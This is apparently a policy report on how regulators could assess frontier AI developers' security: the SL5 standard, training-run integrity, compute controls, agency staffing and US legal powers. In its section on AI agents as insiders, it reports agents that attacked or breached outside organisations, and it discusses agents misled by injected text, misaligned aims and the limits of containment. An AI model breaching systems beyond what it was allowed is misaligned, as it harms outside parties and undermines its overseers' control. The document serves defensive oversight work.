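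Chips are harder to check than software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They require developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, which should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

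An assessor could repeat some of these tests, but finding a small change inside a modern chip takes a specialised laboratory and a trustworthy design or sample for comparison. Most regulators would have to use someone else's laboratory. They could more easily review delivery records to see who handled the chips between the factory and the data centre. Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department map the whole supply chain, including shipping routes, to find where somebody could tamper with a component.

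### The integrity of a training run

To show that nobody interfered with a training run, a developer first has to record what should have happened. It can log the data, code and settings for each stage, then calculate and sign a fingerprint of every saved copy of the model. If somebody later alters a copy, its fingerprint will no longer match the signed one.

The assessor can pick a stage of the training run at random and ask the developer to repeat it from the previous saved copy. The new result may differ slightly from the original for harmless reasons, such as chips adding numbers in a different order, so a machine learning engineer has to judge whether the difference matters. Repeating 1 percent of a run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million. The check is also easy to evade. If somebody tampered with one stage out of 100 and the assessor repeats five, the assessor has only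 a 5 percent chance of repeating the altered stage.

Repeating a training stage won't reveal harmful data either, because the same data will produce the same result. The SL5 standard requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automatic screening, and to have people review what the screening flags. Developers must also record which version of the screening program checked which data, so they can recheck the data when a better version appears. An assessor can confirm all of this from records, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current methods can't reliably find content planted by a sophisticated attacker.

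This makes sabotage harder to rule out than theft. A developer can severely restrict what leaves a training cluster, but it has to let in large amounts of outside training data. *Implications of the AI security gap* suggests that once companies have reasonable protection against theft, sabotage could become so much easier than theft that it deserves more concern. An assessor could honestly report that a developer had followed a careful process, but not that the finished model was free of tampering.

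### Control of the training cluster

Existing inspectors can already judge controls on physical access to training compute. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists guards, badges, biometric checks, cameras and entry logs, with camera and entry records kept for 90 days. It also calls for retired hardware to be stored securely until it is destroyed, with a record of who has handled each piece. An inspector could choose 20 discarded drives from the inventory and ask for proof that the developer destroyed each one. The 90 days may be too short for a developer with a strict egress limit, which can make stealing the weights take longer than that. If staff discovered a 93-day theft on its last day, the recordings of the first three days would already be gone.

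The software that controls a computing cluster matters as much to its security as physical access does. A scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines, and other tools restart machines or change their firmware. An intruder who controls these tools may not need to break into individual machines. The assessor should ask which people and programs have administrator rights, and whether they can erase the record of what they did. Judging the answers requires someone who has operated a cluster, because a permission that looks harmless, such as the right to edit job templates, might let a user run code on every machine.

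An assessor can look for unauthorised jobs by comparing a cluster's available computing time with the time recorded for approved jobs, repairs and idle chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records account for only 7 million, the missing 200,000 chip-hours would be enough to run about 280 chips all month. Electricity readings would provide a second check, since an intruder who can edit the scheduler's records may not be able to edit the power meter's.

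This method won't find somebody who hides extra work inside an approved job. To find that, the assessor would have to choose some jobs and compare what each one did with what the researcher asked for, with help from an engineer who knows how long such jobs normally take.

Someone with physical access could also tamper with the chips in the racks. The SL5 standard requires AI chips to detect tampering and suggests that they could respond by erasing sensitive data. An inspector can check seals and serial numbers, and ask for a new attestation from every chip returned from repair. A hardware laboratory would again have to test whether the tamper protection would stop a skilled attacker.

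### AI agents as insiders

Security staff normally use "insider" to mean an employee or contractor. AI agents now have much of the same access, because developers use them to write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

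An AI agent can cause harm without anyone intending it, for example by misunderstanding an instruction or continuing a task too long. Outsiders may also be able to mislead it through text it reads while working, and its training may have given it aims that its developer didn't want. The usual checks on staff offer little help, since an agent has no criminal record or bank account to examine. A company may also run thousands of copies of the same model, so a fault that would be limited to one person among human staff could affect every copy at once.

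Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, one the security industry had no experience with. She also said that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, although strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

Many protections against spies also work against AI agents. An egress limit, for example, applies whether a person or a program is sending the data. But an assessor has to check that rules written for people still work when agents are involved. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights fails if one of them lets an agent approve on their behalf. The assessor should ask for a list of agents and their permissions, logs that link each action to an agent and a responsible employee, and a demonstration that staff can stop every agent quickly. An experienced security auditor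 could review most of this, but would need an AI engineer to judge what an agent could do by combining its permissions.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their standard in March 2026. They envision an attacker like a team of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect the standard to be used mainly at a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

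The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, so it keeps NIST's wording and adds instructions for SL5. Ten of the controls mostly refer to existing NIST guidance on supply chains.

All machines and offices with access to the protected network must be in rooms that meet US intelligence agencies' rules for their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with shielding against stray electronic signals. Windows and wireless devices are forbidden, and people enter through double doors that let in one person at a time. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network with a hardware limit on outbound data. Each enclave must be in a single building.

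AI chips must prove their identity, block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt data they send to each other, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. Links between buildings need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

The company assigns every job one of five access levels. Applicants fill in a background form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company rechecks staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

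Meeting these requirements takes years of preparation. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to manufacture. Builders have to plan for shielding before they put up the walls, and a company needs time to find and vet enough people to work in pairs around the clock. A developer that waited until a model was clearly dangerous would therefore be too late to protect it at SL5.

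The draft leaves out most of the other controls that SL5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add them later, largely from existing rules for secret government systems. The draft gives no figure for the outbound limit, which each company must set based on the size of its models and the threat it expects. It has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI models, although many of its measures against spies would help. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet foreign staff or how far California and Illinois privacy laws allow monitoring.

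An outsider could check many of the controls. An inspector who has approved secure government rooms could judge the walls, doors and shielding, and anyone could confirm that two encryption devices come from different companies. Other controls leave the important choice to the developer. If a company sets its outbound limit at 1 gigabit a second and keeps to it, an inspector who only compares practice with policy will find nothing wrong, so the regulator would have to judge the limit itself.

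The draft has the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the buildings and doesn't require an outside check. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The failures of self-assessment in health care and defence contracting suggest that self-certification doesn't.

The draft also has no official status. NIST is developing its own overlays for AI and published a concept paper in August 2025. So far, its overlays are much less demanding than the draft. In a January 2026 outline for systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) assumed that a security failure would have only a moderate impact.

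### What exists today

Some of these protections are in commercial use, while others have never left the laboratory or exist only as requirements.

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| Software limits on outbound data | In use in Snowflake's cloud service; Anthropic lists egress limits among the controls on its weights |
| Confidential computing on AI chips | On sale, but not in use on every server and not designed to stop physical attacks |
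| AI chips that don't rely on the host's main processor for protection | Research design from 2024, called Ascend-CC |
| Weight enclaves with hardware limits | Specified in the draft SL5 standard |
| Hardware modules for weights | RAND called for their development in 2024 |
| Reliable detection of planted training data | Unsolved research problem |

Even together, the products on sale don't make a site secure. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* still lists working prototypes among the task force's planned outputs. Assessors should therefore be very sceptical of any claim that a site meets SL5 today.

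### Whether SL5 is reachable

Experts disagree about whether SL5 is necessary or achievable. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's summary of its interviews, in which some experts thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A regulator can't settle the disagreement with public evidence, because the operations that would show who is right are secret.

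People working towards SL5 are more hopeful, but mostly about what a determined effort could achieve. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work was probably about three years late but could still succeed. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts her task force, expects that without a change of course, AI research will become automated before anyone reaches SL5. These opinions are not independent, and because people who run a project have reason to believe in it, their warning about the timetable is more convincing than their hope of success.

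Whether companies attempt strict security may depend on how much it slows their research. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that it would slow research a great deal, because researchers would have to wait for approvals and couldn't take large results out of the protected system. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it requires wide access to the newest models. Thiergart accepts part of this argument. She said that government clearances are too slow for AI companies, that strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers wouldn't agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

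To reduce the burden, the draft standard lets researchers and AI models test new code quickly in confined machines outside the weight enclaves. Companies that train one model across several sites would still have a problem, because the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves and they would have to move large updates on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest exchanging drives daily, but admit that such training may be infeasible.

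Offering a model to the public is an even larger obstacle. RAND noted that most models have to be available online at all times, but the protected network has no outside connection. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model could keep answering users at all under SL5. A company could keep a public copy on less protected servers, but a thief could steal that copy instead. SL5 therefore makes most sense for models that a company uses only internally.

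A small site for such models looks like the most realistic first step. Nevo suggests that the government, as part of a national programme, begin with pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train them. A company that wanted a similar site by 2029 would have to settle its requirements with chip designers and builders very soon. Its regulator would need to review the plans before construction, while changes were still cheap.

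## Staff, money and clearances at the agencies

A regulator that wants to review a developer's building plans needs people who can understand them. Six candidates could supply assessors:

- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body
- CISA
- the AI Security Center at the NSA
- the US Energy Department's national laboratories
- UK AISI, with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their networks
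- the European Commission's AI Office, with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency

The government bodies that know most about AI have little public record of assessing a company's security, and agencies with expertise in breaking into networks have published little about their AI skills.

| Candidate | Staff | Annual budget | Clearances | Security assessment experience | AI expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
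| CAISI | Probably about 30 | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Number unknown; can test in classified settings | None known at a developer | Strong but thinly spread |
| CISA | About 2,400 in late 2025; red team unknown | About $2.9 billion in 2024 | Number unknown | Strong: red teams and chemical site inspections | Unknown |
| NSA AI Security Center | Unknown | Unknown | NSA staff hold them | Penetration tests for defence contractors | Publishes guidance; depth unknown |
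| Energy Department laboratories | Tens of thousands; number available unknown | None known for this work | Common at the weapons laboratories | Long experience of being inspected | Strong in large-scale computing |
| UK AISI and NCSC | AISI about 100; NCSC unknown | AISI about £66 million; NCSC unknown | Number unknown; NCSC is part of an intelligence agency | Strong at NCSC; none known at a developer | Strong at AISI |
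| AI Office and ENISA | AI Office over 125 in 2025, with 38 added in 2026; ENISA just over 100 | AI Office unknown; ENISA about €27 million in 2025 | Unknown | Mostly guidance and certification | Growing at the AI Office |

### What CAISI has tested

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It also announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, for a total of five developers.

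Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none, so that its staff can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

All of this concerns models. NIST doesn't mention anyone examining where a developer keeps its weights or who can read them, and there is no public sign that any of the 40 evaluations included this. CAISI may have done such an examination without disclosing it, and its agreements also cover unspecified research on AI security. But without public evidence, the 40 evaluations can't be counted as experience of assessing developers.

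In the closest known case, which OpenAI described in September 2025, CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two security flaws that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The people who did this work could probably help a red team, but they were testing a product that any customer could use, which is much easier to reach than a developer's internal storage.

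Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares CAISI unfavourably with UK AISI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence of the agencies' relative skill, because developers decide what to include. Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work.

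CAISI's testers could do much of the engineering work in a weight-access audit, such as asking which programs load the weights. They would still need colleagues who know how to sample evidence and document violations so that the findings hold up if challenged.

### CAISI's changes in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in about four months. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

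The centre also stopped publishing its assessments after administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it in June to halt publication while the government carried out the president's new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says the centre kept evaluating models internally. Congress began asking about the halt in August, and in November ABC News still described publication as stopped.

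The halt wouldn't prevent an agency from assessing developers' security, because the agency would have to keep most of its findings secret anyway. But it does make CAISI harder to judge. Outsiders could once read its reports and decide whether its methods were sound, and Congress now has less evidence of whether CAISI could take on a harder job.

By October the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, said three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report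 informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the change think it could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The centre has had little influence so far. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government used export controls to take it offline, but that the results hardly affected the decision.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Officials would be strongly tempted to do so in a security assessment, because a report that a favoured company fell well short of SL3 could hurt its share sale or a government contract. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer version of the same Associated Press story, quotes Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asks what role government testing has if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

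Outsiders have not been able to settle such questions from official documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite its September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

### Funding compared with Britain

Press reports differ on the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI, mostly because one includes a loan to CAISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget according to ABC News. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, based on about $15 million for CAISI this year. That figure includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

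Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million (roughly $88 million). That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million, so both comparisons are about right.

The staff figures are rougher. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, says UK AISI has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would mean CAISI has about 30 people at most. Moving three senior officials to the White House would then involve about a tenth of CAISI's staff.

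The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI is about to grow. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't give the period the money covers, but the sum is about 16 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

American proposals are smaller. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. According to Transformer, the bill would provide $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million, but it has little chance of passing in this Congress. The $20 million would have to pay for model testing first, because CAISI's agreements with developers mainly cover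 testing.

### Britain's two halves

UK AISI does much the same work as CAISI. Its website describes research on the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and on ways to reduce the risks. The institute's red team attacks models and their safeguards. The team's leader told the New York Times that its members try to get forbidden answers out of chatbots, a skill that has little to do with finding a way into a data centre.

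The institute's advantage is its contacts. It works with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. A year later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security.

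The NCSC knows how foreign intelligence services attack networks, and it already approves private companies to test government systems. A joint team from the two bodies would therefore have most of the skills an assessment needs. There is no public record of such a team examining a frontier developer.

Most frontier developers are American, which limits what even a well-staffed British team could do. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days but the institute can no longer take it for granted. A government that objects to foreign officials testing a model would probably object more strongly to them inspecting the building where the model's weights are stored.

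### CISA after the cuts

CISA has the best-documented red team of the American candidates, and that team once spent five months undetected inside a federal agency. CISA has also lost many people. In early March 2025, a contractor wrote publicly that the agency had ended a red-team contract and that more than 100 people had lost their work.

CISA replied on 12 March that it had not laid off its red team, which was still working for federal agencies and critical infrastructure. It said it had ended contracts where it found efficiencies or duplicated effort. Both accounts could be true, since CISA could have kept its own employees but lost most of the contractors who worked with them. CISA's statement didn't include the number of testers before or after the cuts, so outsiders can't calculate how much capacity it lost.

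The agency's whole workforce then fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025. The losses continued to affect its work in 2026. For example, it cut back its voluntary visits to chemical sites.

Three or four red teams would be a small share of CISA's 2,400 staff. But its testers already serve more than a hundred federal agencies, as well as power companies, hospitals and water utilities that ask for help. If Congress gave CISA the job of testing AI developers without new money, those tests would probably replace tests of organizations such as hospitals.

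### The secret agencies and the laboratories

The NSA could supply assessors who know how the most capable attackers work, because it carries out cyber operations itself. Its staff already have clearances, which a new regulator's staff would wait a long time to get. But the agency doesn't publish the size or budget of its AI Security Center, so an official deciding whether the NSA could examine five AI developers would have to ask privately how many of its people have worked on a large training cluster.

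The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ tens of thousands of people. Some of the laboratories do classified work on nuclear weapons design and run some of the world's largest computers. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects the laboratories' security and runs its own cyber tests on them. The office is probably the closest thing the US government has to an inspectorate for sites that hold valuable data and very large computers.

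Assessing outsiders would still be new work for the laboratories. The laboratories might also be too close to the companies because, according to Transformer, the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI developers. A scientist who depends on a developer for a joint project would find it awkward to report that the developer's storage is badly protected.

The TRAINS Taskforce already brings CAISI together with the NSA, CISA and several of these laboratories. It could put together a mixed team faster than any one of them could hire people with the missing skills. Its members have other jobs, however, and being able to meet for a few weeks to evaluate a model doesn't mean they could leave their normal duties for eight months.

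### The European bodies

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and added 38 in the summer of 2026, Financial Express reported, citing the Associated Press. The new staff will monitor companies from startups to OpenAI and DeepSeek under the whole AI Act, including its rules on copyright and transparency. It is not known how many of them have tested a network.

ENISA has security specialists, but it mostly writes guidance, runs exercises and prepares certification schemes. It has just over 100 people to support 27 countries. The AI Office would have to borrow experienced inspectors, and these are more likely to come from national cybersecurity agencies, such as those of France and Germany, which employ far more people.

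### A duty without the staff

An agency can have a duty but almost no staff to carry it out, as pipeline security in the United States shows. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of about 2.7 million miles of pipeline. In December 2018, GAO reported that the branch in charge had 14 full-time staff in 2012 and 2013, only one in 2014, and six by 2018.

GAO found that the shortage had kept TSA from reviewing more pipeline companies. TSA also had no workforce plan setting out the skills it needed, such as how much its staff should know about cybersecurity. Without such a plan, an agency may fill its vacancies with people who know about physical security when the threat is from cyberattacks.

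On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account without multifactor authentication, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Colonial had postponed a voluntary cybersecurity review that TSA offered before the attack.

TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines within weeks. Its officials said that year that they had expanded the pipeline section to 34 positions. GAO told Congress in July 2021 that TSA had acted on most of its earlier recommendations, including one to assess its staffing needs. But TSA's risk assessments still didn't include enough information about cyber threats, and its plan for responding to pipeline incidents dated from 2010.

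More staff might not have stopped the attack, because TSA had no rule requiring Colonial to accept a review. But if Colonial had accepted one, a good reviewer would have had a fair chance of finding the old account. TSA then issued rules much faster than it added people who could judge compliance with them. An AI regulator created after a theft of model weights would face the same problem, and would have more trouble finding qualified applicants.

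### An estimate of the need

Suppose a regulator tests five developers every year, and each test occupies one team for eight months, the length of CISA's exercise at the federal agency. The tests would take 40 team-months a year, or about 3.3 full-time teams. Audits and inspections would need additional staff.

The next table adds the other work, with guesses for the size of each task.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time people |
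|---|---|---|
| Red teams | 3.3 teams of eight | 27 |
| Control audits | Five people for three months at each developer | 6 |
| Inspections | 3,000 hours a year at each developer | 9 |
| Plan reviews, hardware, legal work and secure records | Fixed staff | 10 |
| Total | | 52 |

If each person costs $250,000 a year, including office space and equipment, 52 people would cost $13 million a year. That is more than CAISI's appropriation, and 52 people is well above its present staff. CAISI therefore could not do this work by reallocating its existing staff and money.

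The length of the tests affects the result most. If each test took 14 weeks, as under Britain's CBEST scheme for banks, the regulator would need only about 1.4 teams, or 11 people, instead of 3.3 teams. Testing each developer every second year would halve the number of red teams needed. But teams take holidays and need time to build new tools. If they spent ten months a year on tests, the regulator would need four teams.

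The estimate of 52 people is small by government standards. Even after shrinking, CISA has more than 40 times as many. The difficulty is finding people with the right mix of skills. Perhaps 15 of the 52 would need to understand large AI systems well enough to argue with the engineers who built them, and those 15 could earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

### Pay and hiring speed

The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Anthropic was then advertising security engineering jobs at more than $300,000, excluding equity, a gap that an agency can't close with small bonuses.

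Special pay schemes help only once they are running, which can take years. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity staff, with much higher salaries, but the department did not open it until November 2021. With a similar delay, an AI regulator would miss several generations of models.

UK AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the companies. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. The Indian Express reports that Xander Davies, who leads its red team, joined around the time he could have taken a technology job in San Francisco. Early access to the newest models and the freedom to publish are probably a large part of the attraction. CAISI can still offer early access, but researchers who want a public record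 of their work have less reason to join while its reports stay secret.

Davies is American, but an American agency that required a clearance for every job could not hire a British citizen with the same skills. Even an American may wait many months for a Top Secret clearance, and a good candidate can accept another offer in that time. The agency could let new staff begin with unclassified work, such as auditing access records, and give only a cleared minority access to classified attack methods.

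Frequent changes at the top make all of this harder. A candidate who asks who will run CAISI next year can't get an answer.

### Secondments and conflicts of interest

Agencies can borrow staff faster than they can hire them. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments, national laboratories and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. Companies can't lend staff this way. In Britain, the NCSC's Industry 100 scheme brings in company employees, often for a day or so a week, while their employers keep paying them.

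An AI regulator could borrow testers from a bank or a telephone company with little trouble, but borrowing them from AI developers would be much riskier. An engineer on loan from one developer would see its rivals' defences, then return to colleagues who would value knowing how those rivals organise their clusters. Even without a deliberate leak, some of that knowledge could influence later decisions.

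Former employees of AI developers often own shares in the company they left, and these can be hard to sell while the company is private. US criminal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, so a former OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares could not assess OpenAI. The engineer probably shouldn't assess Anthropic either, because a damaging finding there might raise the value of OpenAI's shares. If 10 of the regulator's 15 AI experts had shares in AI developers, it might have only five people available for any assessment.

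Buying out officials' shares in AI developers, or making officials sell them before they start, would solve part of the conflict of interest. Assessors who hope to work for a developer also have a reason to be lenient with it. A waiting period before they can join a company they have assessed would help, though it would make the job less attractive.

Burns's removal shows that a past employer can count against someone even if they hold no shares in it. Some officials thought the White House pushed him out because of its quarrel with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Most people who know how to secure a frontier training cluster learned it at one of the few frontier developers, so a government that rules out former employees of a company it dislikes will lose a good part of an already small group.

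### The assessor as a target

A thief who broke into the regulator could read the security plans of all five developers. The plans would show where each developer stores its weights, which accounts can access them and which security fixes are unfinished. The regulator would be the weakest place to attack even if every developer were well protected.

A very similar incident occurred in January 2024, when intruders used a flaw in a remote-access product to break into CISA's online system for its chemical security programme. The system held site security plans, assessments of each site's weaknesses and personal details of people companies had submitted for vetting. CISA said that the data were encrypted and that it had found no evidence of theft, but it warned the companies that the intruders might have had access.

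The law authorising the programme had expired six months earlier, but CISA still had the plans on an internet-connected system. A regulator should therefore set a deletion date for each document and decide in advance what happens to its files if its legal authority ends.

Intelligence agencies can also lose sensitive material. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Clearances reduce the chance that an employee will steal such tools, but a cleared employee can still expose them by mistake.

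The danger has also increased as AI models have become better at finding software flaws. The Straits Times reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An agency that collected security plans through an ordinary web portal might have had only hours to protect them.

Assessors can best protect the most sensitive material by reading it at the developer's site and taking away only their conclusions. The agency should store anything it must keep on a network without an internet connection, with a separate key for each developer, so that one stolen account can't open all five files. Two people should approve any bulk copying, and the agency should promise to tell a developer within hours if an unauthorized person may have seen its plan.

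Assessors should never need a copy of the weights. A regulator that tests both models and security may also hold access keys to unreleased models with their safeguards removed. A criminal might want those keys even more than the security plans, so the regulator would be wise to keep the two on separate systems and assign them to different staff.

Assessors will also want to use AI tools to summarise thousands of pages of evidence. If a tool runs on an AI developer's servers, the agency might send that developer a rival's security plan. The agency could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own isolated machines, though that model might be somewhat weaker.

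Before it accepts the first plan, the agency should hire an outside red team to attack the agency's own systems, and it should show the developers the results. A company will be more willing to give the agency a list of its weaknesses if the agency has had its own security tested.

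## What United States law lets officials demand and inspect

To enter a developer's data centre, even an agency with skilled assessors and a safe place for their files needs the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law specifically to let officials examine how frontier developers protect their model weights. Several states have laws that touch on the subject, and some older federal laws might apply indirectly.

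Legal authority consists of five powers, and an agency can have some without the others. Suppose a developer claims that only 50 people can read the weights of its best model.

- With the power to set a standard, the agency can require the developer to keep that number small and review the list every month.
- With the power to demand documents, it can make the developer hand over its list of accounts and its access logs.
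- With the power to enter and inspect, its assessors can go to the data centre and look at the cluster's settings themselves.
- With the power to test systems, its red team can try to take a dummy file.
- With the power to order repairs or a halt, it can make the developer close a route to the weights, or stop using the cluster until it has done so.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has all five of these powers over nuclear plants. An agency with only some of them is much weaker than it looks. If it can demand documents but can't enter facilities, it has to trust that the developer's records are complete. If it can inspect but has no standard to inspect against, it may find a serious weakness that breaks no rule.

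Lawmakers have to be especially careful when they give inspectors a right to enter. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business owner turns them away, even though Congress had given them a right to enter. Inspectors can get a warrant without suspecting a crime, for example by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. But a developer could delete logs or move files while inspectors wait for the warrant, so an AI security law should also require developers to preserve their records.

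### Federal arrangements that depend on consent

CAISI's agreements with five developers give it no power over them. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can test a model that a developer provides and tell the developer what it found, but the developer decides what to do about it. If CAISI asked to see who can read the weights, the developer could legally refuse.

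The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 also relies on consent. Press accounts differ, perhaps because an earlier draft was stricter. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the signed order gives it 30.

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This is narrower than a 30-day review before public release, since those partners may get the model well before the public does. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory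 licence or permit for new models.

The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access to a model. Officials given access to a model would have to protect it, but the order doesn't require its developer to do the same. Another section tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter some thieves, but it doesn't let anyone check a developer's security.

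The framework may also miss the models most worth stealing. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's AI policy, points out that the access rules apply to models a company plans to release. It estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside leading companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model. The think tank proposes, among other things, that companies report regularly to agencies, perhaps monthly, and include weaknesses in their models and infrastructure. This would give officials a power to demand documents about security if the president made the reports compulsory and had the legal authority to do so.

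The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, also from June 2026, comes closest to a federal security assessment. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, shared threat intelligence, and better physical and cyber security at data centres. This covers much of what an assessor would want to do, but a developer that knows its security is poor could decline to take part.

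The memorandum is stricter about what the government buys. It orders agencies to write baseline AI security practices and methods for checking high-security AI systems, but both are for national security agencies and the systems they use. It also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One of those policies is to ensure that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

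An agency could go further in its contracts, for example by requiring a right to inspect the developer's training cluster as a condition of sale. A developer could forgo the contract, as it could with a facility clearance. The agency might also decide that it needs the model more than the inspection, and the memorandum allows waivers of up to a year for companies whose contracts the agency would otherwise have to end.

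### The White House Accord and its outside auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the results.

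The accord quoted at length in Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* has an outside auditor assess whether internal controls, and the monitoring and detection that go with them, work as intended. Those controls should monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models and ensure that models don't hack other systems. The quoted commitments don't mention theft of weights or access to training clusters, so an auditor could do everything the accord requires without checking who can copy the model, which a regulator would want to know.

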